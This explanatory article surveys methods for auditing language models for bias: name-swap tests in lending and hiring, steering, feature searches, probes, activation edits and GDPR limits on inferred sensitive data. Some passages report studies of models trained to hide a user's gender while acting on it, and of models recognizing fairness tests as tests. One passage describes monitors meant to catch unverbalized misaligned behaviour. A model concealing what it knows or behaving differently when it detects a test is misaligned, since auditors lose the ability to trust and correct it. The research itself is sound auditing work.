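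All of this fits Ahsan and Wallace's explanation, as does the failed search for race features in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. But ablation could also have failed because of the dictionaries or the way the features were chosen. The dictionaries were fairly small, and Google had trained them on the base models rather than the chat versions. The researchers also chose features by their labels instead of ranking all 16,000 by their contribution to the gap between the Black and White versions of each note.

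An auditor could separate these possibilities by training a linear probe for race on the raw activations and removing the probe's direction from them. If the gap closes, the model represented race along one direction, and the dictionary or the choice of features missed it. If the gap remains and the model still works normally, the case for entanglement is much stronger.

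## Lending and hiring audits where the outputs look fair

The clinical audit began with a measurable gap between Black and White patients. In lending and hiring, current models often treat matched applicants alike, and the auditor has to judge how strong that result is as evidence of fairness.

Older models showed more obvious bias in such tests. Bowen, Price and colleagues varied the applicant's stated race in real loan applications and gave them to several generations of models from three companies. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Simply telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap. Bowen and colleagues warned that bias through proxies such as names might be harder to detect.

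### Equal approvals in a mortgage audit

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary paper from May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann looked for hidden bias of this kind in Gemma-3-12B. Both work at the Bank of England, but the views in the paper are their own.

The audit used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and county. They differed only in the applicant's name, which came from a list of 15 typically Black names or 15 typically White ones. The model could answer only A for approve or B for deny.

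Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. If the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in approval rates runs from about half a point in favour of Black names to three-quarters of a point in favour of White ones. The margin between the model's scores for A and B didn't differ meaningfully by name either.

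Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations on the last token of each prompt, where the model makes its decision. At each layer $l$ they subtracted the average activation for White names from the average for Black names to get the difference in means, $\mu^l$. The length of this vector rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies information about race through its layers and suppresses it at the end.

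Much of that growth may have occurred because the activations themselves grew. The difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew at roughly the same rate as they did. The final drop could also come from rescaling, which models normally apply to their activations just before scoring the next token. The cosine similarity between the paired activations fell slightly at the last layer, whereas it should have risen if that layer had erased the difference.

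### Reversing decisions by steering

Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model with the difference to test whether it could affect decisions. Adding $\alpha\,\mu^l$ pushes an activation towards applicants with Black names, and subtracting it pushes towards those with White names. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 40 on 100 pairs.

| Original decision | Push towards | Effect in Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
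| White name, approved (32) | Black names | Nearly all became denials at layers 18 to 24 with $\alpha = 40$ |
| Black name, approved (31) | White names | Little |
| White name, denied (68) | Black names | Little |
| Black name, denied (69) | White names | Little |

Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also approved both groups alike. But in Qwen, steering worked best on applications with Black names and in later layers. In Llama, steering mostly made the model stop answering properly.

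Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the one-sided effect as a hidden directional bias. But if changing the race difference simply raised or lowered creditworthiness in the model, pushing denied Black applicants towards White names should have produced approvals. It rarely did, possibly because the denied applicants were further from the threshold. An auditor could check this by comparing approvals and denials with equally narrow margins.

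The answer letters are another possible cause. The prompt always used A for approval and B for denial, so an intervention that only made the letter B more likely would look like prejudice. Swapping the letters in half the prompts would test this. The reversal between Gemma and Qwen could reflect different associations in the two models, but it would also be unsurprising if the direction of the effect depended on incidental details such as the answer letters.

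### Strong steering and normal use

The pushes that had an effect were very large. The natural difference is about 1% of the activation's size, so $\alpha = 40$ adds a change about 40% as large as the activation. No experiment used an $\alpha$ between 0 and 5. Swapping the name produces the natural difference, so the original audit was roughly a test at $\alpha = 1$, and it found no gap. The steering results therefore don't show that any ordinary applicant would get a different decision because of a name.

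Placebo tests are the best reply to this objection. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average differences were much smaller, both in absolute terms and relative to the activations, and adding them flipped far fewer approvals. Changing the name without changing the racial group is evidently not enough to produce the result.

The placebo vectors were shorter, though, so multiplying them by the same $\alpha$ gave a weaker intervention. If the researchers matched names at random within a group, the individual differences would also have largely cancelled out in the average. The tests support the claim that the model distinguishes the two groups of names, but not that the direction between them has a special effect on lending. Testing the second claim would require scaling the placebo vectors and some random ones to the same length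 as the race vector.

Length also complicates their cross-layer experiment. Adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 flipped every approved White application at $\alpha = 10$, a much lower $\alpha$ than layer 24's own difference needed. They conclude that the late-layer difference carries information relevant to decisions and isn't just noise. But the vector from layer 46 is longer, so it changes the activations more at the same $\alpha$.

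Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could ask AI vendors to show that injecting such differences doesn't systematically change outcomes. A perfectly fair model could fail this test if there is no limit on how strongly the differences are injected. Tripathy and Buckmann also show that someone could deliberately make the model discriminate, so a successful audit covers only the model and instructions it tested.

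### What a failed feature search means

The same study searched for race features in Gemma Scope 2, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. The researchers ranked features by how much their strength on the last token varied with the applicant's race, after controlling for the financial details and county. None of the top features was recognisably connected with race.

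They suggest that the model may spread race across many features, or that the dictionaries may be too small to have a feature for it. The first possibility would explain why steering worked when the search did not, because steering uses the whole difference at once. The second is easy to test, because Google DeepMind also released dictionaries of about 64,000, 256,000 and a million features at these four layers. For one of the settings, it also released versions trained from other random seeds, so an auditor can check whether a result survives retraining.

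Dictionary size alone is probably not the answer. Common concepts usually get a feature even in a small dictionary, and Ahsan and Wallace found race features in hospital notes using Gemma-2 dictionaries of the same width. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark of sparse autoencoders, absorption scores got worse as the Gemma dictionaries grew, so a wider dictionary could make a general race feature less complete.

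A more likely reason is that the mortgage applications suggest race only through names, whereas the main feature in the hospital notes responded to the term "African-American". A dictionary might represent the names with features for particular first names, which a researcher looking for race would pass over. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that names also suggest social class, so the difference between the two groups of names may not be purely racial.

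The signal is also faint. A difference that is 1% of the activation's length is only 0.01% of its squared length, so a dictionary could leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries also set any feature strength below a learned threshold to zero, so a race feature could exist and still be zero on the last token for every applicant. Searching the tokens of the name would be more likely to find it.

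If a search finds no race features, an auditor should check that the method can detect them before interpreting the result. One way is to add "Race: Black" or "Race: White" to the same applications and search again. If race features appear, the dictionary can represent race at that point, and the names were too weak or too indirect a cue. If none appear, the original search was not a valid test of what the model infers from names.

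When a search for a single feature fails, comparing probes can help show whether the information about the group is spread across many features or missing from the dictionary, provided the training and test sets use different names. If all the feature strengths together predict the group but no single one predicts it well, the information is spread out. If a probe on the reconstruction error also predicts the group, the dictionary has left out at least some of the information.

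Without these checks, an auditor can report only that no recognisable race feature appeared in these dictionaries, at these layers and on this token.

### Realistic context in hiring tests

A fair result in a simple output test can be misleading. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave eight models real résumés from IT workers, changing the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In the simple version, which asked only whether to interview the candidate, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was below 2 percentage points in the four open models.

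They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, so an auditor who tested only for discrimination against Black applicants or women would have missed it.

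Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. But wording does matter in other settings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) links gender bias to whether a job advert uses assertive or communal vocabulary.

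Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the explanations mentioned either. This comes close to the stricter test suggested for the clinical audit, since the model reasoned before it answered. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed because the model's answers were unstable, but the overall gap of 10 to 11 points was too large for instability alone to explain.

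Adding details about an applicant to the prompt can narrow or widen a racial gap. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models from 2024 what interest rate to offer 197 simulated mortgage applicants, varying each applicant's stated race. When the prompt gave only a credit score, Llama 3.1 8B recommended rates that were on average 59 basis points higher for Black applicants (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Adding income, debts and other details reduced the gap to 5 basis points, but in the 70B version it increased the gap from 13 to 32. The auditor therefore needs to test the prompt that the lender or employer will use.

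### How small a bias the test can detect

Newer models may have improved. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications differed only in names suggesting race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. There was weak evidence of higher ratings for Black candidates in hiring, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale.

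This study is especially useful because Vohra and Ravikiran measured how small a bias their analysis could have detected. They planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether the analysis recovered them. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08, but the uncertainty range for the smaller one included zero.

The hiring audit included enough extra rankings to rule out a penalty as large as 0.067 rank positions, the largest in an earlier study of charitable aid. The lending and triage audits could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty of 0.067.

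The models also identified the more obvious tests as tests. They ranked candidates as equal every time the applications differed only in a name or a detail such as a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in about 89% of cases. When the applications also varied in quality, they volunteered this explanation in only 2% of cases. Perfect ties are therefore uninformative, and an auditor should hide the comparison among applications of differing quality.

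These prompts were deliberately minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found little bias with minimal prompts in 2025. The newer result doesn't show whether current models would stay fair if the prompt included a careers page and a strict hiring quota.

### Removing race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the four open models. They found a race direction and a gender direction at each layer by comparing average activations for the two groups in a separate, artificial dataset. For each direction $u$, scaled to length 1, they then changed every activation $v$ as follows:

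$$v' = v - \left(v\cdot u - b\right)u$$

The constant $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along $u$. If those averages were 3 for Black candidates and 1 for White candidates, every activation's value along $u$ would be set to 2. Setting the value to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

With instructions alone, the race gaps in the realistic tests reached 11 points. After the researchers also edited the activations, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. That test compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. Because the directions used in the edit came from a different dataset and a different kind of cue, this result is good evidence that they represent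 something general about race.

The edit had side effects, which differed between models.

| Model | Change in general knowledge score (MMLU) | Interview rate in the realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 points | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 points | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 points | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 points | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the last row, where Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points. With equal numbers in each group, raising one group's rate to match the other's changes the overall rate by at most half the gap. The largest gap they saw in any single combination was about 15 points, which allows a rise of only about 7.5. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

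Cook and Kazinnik had less success in lending. They built a race direction from sentences that differed only in "Black" or "white", then steered the model against it, which reduced the average gap in interest rates by about a third. They chose the best steering strength using the same applications on which they reported the result, so the improvement on new applicants is probably smaller. Zero was among the strengths they tried, so the reported gap couldn't have increased.

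### Transfer between tasks

A race direction is much more useful to an auditor if it works on tasks other than the one used to find it. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tests this on invented university and job applications with two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black names.

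The researchers looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry race, rather than a single direction. They trained it so that replacing this part of one applicant's activation with another's would change the decision as if the names had been swapped. The best subspace in Gemma used 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions and produced the decision expected from a name swap up to 85% of the time.

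The study's bias score measures the spread of decisions across four racial groups with the same qualifications, from 0, when every group gets the same decision, to 50, when two groups are always accepted and two are always rejected. Replacing each applicant's representation in the race subspace with the average over all races cut Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions. In hiring, the same method cut the score from 8.6 to 5.3 with a subspace trained on that task. Instructions not to discriminate either made the bias worse or led Gemma to reject nearly everyone.

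Nguyen and Tan then applied the admissions subspace to three new settings.

| New setting | Bias score before | After averaging race | Result of a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 after removing a random subspace |
| Admissions, as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11, but with nearly everyone rejected | 6.52 after removing a random subspace |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 5.05 after averaging the whole activation |

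The paper counts the transfer to hiring as a success, but a random subspace achieved more than two-thirds of the reduction in bias. In the bulleted version, the share of applicants accepted fell from about 41% to 4%, so the lower bias score means little. When race was stated, averaging the whole activation did almost as well as averaging only the race subspace. In LLaMA, averaging the race subspace didn't meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting.

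This seems to conflict with the hiring study, whose race directions transferred from artificial data to real résumés. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and changed one race direction at every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 dimensions, which they had trained on a particular decision, at one layer and only on the last token. A subspace that large could easily have picked up details of the admissions task along with race. Whichever method an auditor uses, the direction needs to be tested again, with random controls, on each new task and prompt format.

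### Combining the output test and the feature search

The two kinds of evidence can agree or disagree, and each combination supports a different conclusion.

| Outputs | Feature | What the auditor may conclude | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Found | The model represents the attribute, but the test detected no effect on decisions | Realistic prompts, other cues and the smallest gap the test could detect |
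| Fair | Not found | The test detected no bias, which doesn't mean the model is blind to the attribute | The same output checks, plus a probe and a search with the attribute stated |
| Unfair | Found | The model treats the groups differently, and the feature is a possible cause | Swap the feature's value between paired prompts, with matched random features as a control |
| Unfair | Not found | The model treats the groups differently, for reasons the search didn't identify | A probe, other layers and tokens, and attribution on the decision |

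"Fair" here means that the auditor has enough data to rule out a gap larger than a limit chosen beforehand. A non-significant result alone isn't enough.

Unfair outputs are still unfair if a search finds no feature that explains them, because the applicants still got different decisions. Finding a feature doesn't establish that it caused the unfairness. In the clinical audit, ablating race features left most of the gaps in place.

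If a model's outputs are fair but a sensitive feature is present, the feature may be harmless, or it could be an early warning of bias. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks used attribution to find the features that most affected yes-or-no decisions in simple tests. Models with more race and gender features among them tended to show more bias when the tests included realistic context. However, the analysis covered only a few models and could have been run in many ways, and a similar attempt to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. For now, finding such features justifies running more realistic output tests on the model but doesn't justify failing it.

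## Auditing what a model infers about its users

The lending and hiring audits tested how a model treats people described in a prompt. A chatbot can also treat its users differently based on indirect cues, such as a mention of a husband, a dialect word or a question about hot flushes. The auditor has to find out whether the model represents a user's gender, age, race or health when the user hasn't stated it, and whether that representation changes the model's answer.

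It is sometimes appropriate for a model to change its answer based on what it infers about a user. Most women aged 19 to 50 need about 18 mg of iron a day and most men about 8 mg, so correctly guessing whether the user is a man or a woman would improve an answer about iron. The same guess shouldn't affect advice on desk posture. Users can't correct a guess that the model never mentions. In 2024 a Harvard team addressed this with a chatbot dashboard that used probes to show users the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status the model seemed to have inferred for them.

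### Guesses about users who gave no clues

The simplest test is to ask the model. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, had 18 models guess who had written each of 212 questions. They had filtered out questions with names, pronouns or cultural references, leaving neutral ones in the style of "What should I know before going on a cruise?" The models had to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education, with two options for each (for race, only Black or White). For each attribute $A$, the response rate is

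$$RR_A = \frac{R_A}{Q}$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions and $R_A$ the number on which the model picked an option instead of answering "unknown" or similar. The questions contain no evidence about the writer, so the ideal rate is zero.

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models didn't consistently decline more often than smaller ones. Some models were cautious only about the attributes that auditors usually test. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, seldom guessed race or gender but guessed education on more than 95% of questions.

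The models' guesses about users leaned heavily towards male, White, well-off, urban and highly educated. When they guessed "female", the question was often about caregiving, hospitality, wellness or planning a trip. For a question about a cruise, one model's stated reason was a supposed female preference for planning ahead.

If a model assumes every user is White, that assumption can't make it treat two users differently, though its answers may suit some of them badly. If its guess instead changes with the topic, the guess could lead it to treat users differently.

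The test's main weakness is that it prompts the model to guess, and a model that guesses on request may not do so while answering the cruise question. Panda and colleagues argue that asking outright exposes tendencies that would otherwise stay hidden, and they report that the inferred attributes can shape later answers. But if an answer changes when a model is given an attribute, that shows only that the model would use the attribute if it had it. They also found that prompts encouraging the models to abstain greatly reduced the guessing, but the inferred attribute might still be present in the activations.

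### Models trained to conceal a user's gender

A model that declines to name a user's gender may still act on it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to do this so that they could test auditing tools against a known answer. They trained one copy of Gemma-2-9B's chat version to answer as if every user were female, and another as if every user were male. The training data for each copy included 500 questions with answers suited to that gender, plus examples of the model refusing to state the user's gender. On new two-choice questions, the copies gave the gendered answer about as reliably as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender.

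A smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, then predicted the gender from a single conversation, with or without extra information. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Information given to the guesser | Correct, general questions | Correct, direct questions about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 52% | 50% |
| Plus words from the logit lens | 68% | 66% |
| Plus words closest to the active features' directions | 58% | 61% |
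| Plus labels of the active features | 85% | 87% |
| Plus feature labels from the original model | 50% | not reported |
| Plus a reply whose opening words the researchers wrote | not reported | 95% |
| Plus a user's message written by the model | not reported | 98% |

The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it directly into scores for the next word. To choose which features to pass on, Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

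$$\text{score}_i = \bar f_i \,\ln\frac{1}{d_i}$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength on the selected tokens and $d_i$ is its activation density. A feature with strength 2 that is active on 10% of all tokens scores 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. A feature half as strong that is active on only 0.01% of tokens scores 9.2, so it ranks higher. This keeps features for punctuation and grammar from crowding out the rest.

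The fifth row is the most useful control. The guesser was given the same conversations, but the labels came from the original model, which had never learned the secret, and accuracy fell to chance. The 85% therefore reflects something that training added to the activations, rather than a guess from the text.

Two text-only methods did even better. In one, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In the other, the model continued the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret apparently had less effect. A default guess of "male" can't explain these scores, because it would be wrong for every conversation with the female version. Auditors should try such prompts, if their interface allows them, before building more elaborate methods.

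In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (July 2026) tested more tools on the same models, without showing the tools the models' replies. Feature labels reached only 72% accuracy on average and 58% on direct questions. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a different dictionary and passed on 20 labels per prompt, compared with as many as 200 in the earlier study. They also kept only labels that explicitly mentioned gender, which they describe as the earlier study's practice too. Without that filter, accuracy fell to chance. Feature labels can evidently confirm a suspicion about gender, but this result gives little reason to expect them to reveal a trait that the auditor hasn't thought of.

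An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 91%. The researchers' own agent, HARP, scored 94%. HARP can search a database of 26 million activations stored with their source texts, but for gender it used a simpler method. It wrote contrasting sentences, computed a difference-in-means direction from them, and checked which way the activations on words such as "I" and "my" pointed. The result is best read as further evidence for using such directions, which had already matched or beaten features at detecting concepts. HARP also subtracted the original model's activations first, to isolate what training had added. An auditor of a commercial model usually doesn't have access to the original model, though Balasubramanian and Feizi report that the subtraction helped only slightly.

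These experiments test the tools and provide little evidence about ordinary models. Training fixed the gender in advance, so the models never had to infer it from a cue, and the signal could be unusually easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data. Their earlier draft did not include that data, and the internal tools looked unrealistically effective on another of their models.

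### Reading depression scores from activations

Health is harder to infer than gender because it varies by degree. Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, asked 704 people eight open questions about symptoms of depression and required at least 30 words per answer. The participants then completed standard depression and anxiety questionnaires, which gave the researchers scores to predict.

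They first tried text alone, giving language models each person's written answers and asking the models to fill in the questionnaire for that person. Gemma-2-9B's scores correlated with people's own scores at 0.56 to 0.78 for individual questions and 0.87 for the total. The same written answers predicted total anxiety scores with a correlation of 0.75, although none of the open questions came from an anxiety questionnaire.

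Next, they averaged the model's activations over each answer and used the averages to train a supervised sparse autoencoder, which learns features that both reconstruct the activations and predict a known score. This method can find a signal that an existing dictionary lacks. The search that found features for suicide but none for mania could not do this. For people whose answers were not used in training, the predictions correlated with the true scores at about 0.6 or higher. When the researchers shifted the activations towards more or less severe symptoms, most of the model's questionnaire answers moved in the same direction.

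The activations contain a usable estimate of how depressed the writer is, and the model draws on it when asked to fill in a questionnaire. But reading the activations was no more accurate than giving the model the text and asking. The participants had also just described their symptoms in detail, and Onysk and Huys suggest that their results are probably near the upper limit for text that relates less directly to a person's state of mind. The study did not test two things an auditor would want to know: whether the model makes the same estimate when a user asks for help with a budget, and whether its advice becomes gentler or more cautious as a result.

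The estimates were also biased for individuals. On each question's 0-to-3 scale, the text-based scores were about 1.0 too high for people who reported no symptom and 0.7 too low for those who reported the most severe level. A service that acted on these estimates would treat many healthy users as mildly depressed.

### Tools that describe activations in sentences

Probes and filtered feature labels require the auditor to name a trait first. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average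 error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert_2^2$$

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations, but only from a fixed list of features. If the list has no feature for "a nurse whose first language is Polish", the auditor has to notice that several broader features are active together. A verbalizer can write the phrase directly. But because it is a language model, it can also add details that are not in the activation, whereas a feature's strength comes from a simple calculation on the activation.

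In Anthropic's most relevant case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five conversations, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model later switched to and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The team then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to look for signs of a user's "real" language.

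This is good evidence that an unstated assumption about a user changed the answer, since the output and the training data both support it. But the count of language names is weaker evidence than it seems, because a description that mentions Russian could reflect either a belief about the user or a plan to reply in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the input text, where they could establish the truth, and found that many were false. The error rate did not fall with more training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that did not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred on several tokens were also more likely to be true, so an auditor might give some weight to "the user is an older person" if it appears on eight of ten tokens, and very little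 to a single mention of "a retired teacher from Ohio".

Checking whether a claim repeats across tokens won't catch every error. If an activation represents knitting and grandchildren, the verbalizer could itself infer that the user is an elderly woman and repeat that inference on every token. In Anthropic's tests, the descriptions recovered users' gender and occupation from context, but the researchers expect a language model reading the full text would also score well.

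The question put to an activation oracle can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian can produce a plausible "yes" even when the activation provides little support for it. Simple rewording changed the scores of Anthropic's oracles by about 10% in either direction. Balasubramanian and Feizi found related problems in an oracle trained to detect concepts. Its AUC was 0.877 on a mixed set of texts but 0.756 when the texts without the concept were on a closely related topic, so it was partly relying on surface cues. HARP's AUC fell only from 0.892 to 0.856.

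Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute. The main stage of training one for Gemma-3-27B took 36 hours on 16 H100 processors. Each description has about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. For a first look that takes less compute, auditors can use the Jacobian lens, which lists words for the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a preliminary result on an improved version that works mostly by discarding noisy data. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration.

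### Anthropic's production monitors

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that reads only text could miss more. Another reason is the growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

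Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are meant to catch misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't put into words, so their use in production is little evidence of how well they would detect an unfair assumption about a user. A bias auditor would need to measure that separately, with users whose traits are known.

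### A procedure for auditing inferences about users

An audit can combine the output test with a reading of the activations:

1. Write conversations that hint at each value of the trait, using several kinds of cue. Include some questions where the trait should affect the answer and others where it shouldn't.
2. Compare the answers, with harmless paraphrases as a control, and record whether the model ever mentions the trait.
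3. Read the activations before the reply begins. Use a probe trained on different cues and, if one is available, a tool that describes activations in sentences.
4. Give the visible text alone to the language model that interprets the readings, and have it guess the trait.
5. Steer the model from one value of the trait to the other, with random directions of the same length as a control. Check whether the answers change as they did in step 2.

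The fourth step checks whether the readings from the model improve the interpreter's accuracy. If the interpreter identifies the user's gender correctly 80% of the time from the text alone and 82% with the readings added, the readings have contributed almost nothing, even though 82% sounds impressive. Feature labels contributed much more in the gender experiment, where they raised accuracy from 52% to 85%. The auditor can also attach each reading to a different user's conversation. If accuracy stays the same, the interpreter is not using the readings.

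This control doesn't fully work for a verbalizer or an oracle, because the tool can recover the prompt's words from an activation and base its answer on them. The two versions of Gemma-2-9B avoid the problem, since they can receive identical prompts and still differ in the gender they assume. An auditor who can train the deployed model could make a similar pair for age or religion and check that the tool distinguishes the two versions.

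Auditors need to compare a probe trained on the model with one trained on an untrained copy, whose weights are random. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for random networks. A random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a probe could learn to detect "husband" in them. If a probe identifies women just as well in the random copy, it is probably detecting the word, and its accuracy is not evidence of what the real model has inferred.

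When a cue is obvious, the text-only guesser will do well, and the fourth step can't show whether the model has inferred the same thing. The steering test then matters most. If women get shorter answers about investing, and steering towards "male" lengthens them while steering in random directions does not, the auditor has good evidence that the model's representation of gender affects its advice. If steering has no effect, the direction may be wrong, or the model may be responding to the cue itself, such as a mention of childcare costs, without inferring the user's gender.

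## Risks of publishing and using a catalogue of sensitive features

A company could sort its users with the same tool that lets an auditor read a user's gender or health from a model's activations. Much of that tool is public. On Neuronpedia, anyone can search more than 50 million features by label or by entering text, and can steer a model with the features they find.

### Profiling users

Once a company runs a model with a sparse autoencoder attached, profiling users takes little extra work. It can pick a feature for HIV or homosexuality, record how strongly the feature activates on each user's messages, and flag the accounts that pass a threshold. An insurer could then charge those users more. In 2026 a Microsoft subsidiary had to pay a record fine over similarly sensitive data from the gay dating app Grindr, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site Netzpolitik.

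Features probably add little to what such a company can already do. It can search messages for "HIV", ask a language model to read them, or train a plain probe, which usually detects a concept at least as well as features do. In the depression study, a model that read people's written answers estimated their scores as accurately as estimates from the activations. The advantage of a feature is convenience, because somebody else has already found and labelled it.

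The tags would also often be wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 400 have HIV and 240 of those mention it. Suppose 3% of the other users also mention HIV, because they are nurses, students or relatives. A feature that detected mentions perfectly would tag 240 + 2,988 = 3,228 people, and only 7% of them would have HIV. The company would have exposed 240 people's diagnoses and treated 2,988 others as if they had HIV too.

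A bias audit can avoid creating such tags because it uses averages over groups of test prompts. Auditors don't need to store a feature's strength next to an account number.

### Inferred data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits processing personal data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or that concerns health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data and some biometric data, and it allows exceptions, such as explicit consent. Sex and age aren't on the list, so an audit that compares men's and women's records falls under the GDPR's ordinary rules. A record showing that someone is transgender is harder to classify, and may well reveal health data.

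The list also covers facts that a reader can only infer, as the EU's highest court, the CJEU, decided in August 2022 in case C-184/20. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. The declarations didn't mention sexual orientation, but readers could often deduce it from the partner's name, so the Court ruled that publishing them was processing sensitive data.

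The Court rejected a distinction between data "revealing" ethnic origin and data "concerning" sexual orientation, the terms used in Article 9, although "concerning" could imply a more direct link. One reason was that the GDPR itself defines health data as data that reveal something about a person's health. The Court added that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection.

Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* groups two similar later rulings with the first. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The 2024 case concerned people ordering pharmacy-only medicines online, who might have been buying for someone else. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* explains that the Court required only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the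 customer. A company therefore probably can't defend an HIV tag by arguing that it is often wrong, although it is unclear whether a 7% chance would be enough for Article 9 to apply.

British courts have interpreted special category data more narrowly. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) cites UK cases in which courts looked at the information in its immediate context, or asked how an ordinary reader would understand it.

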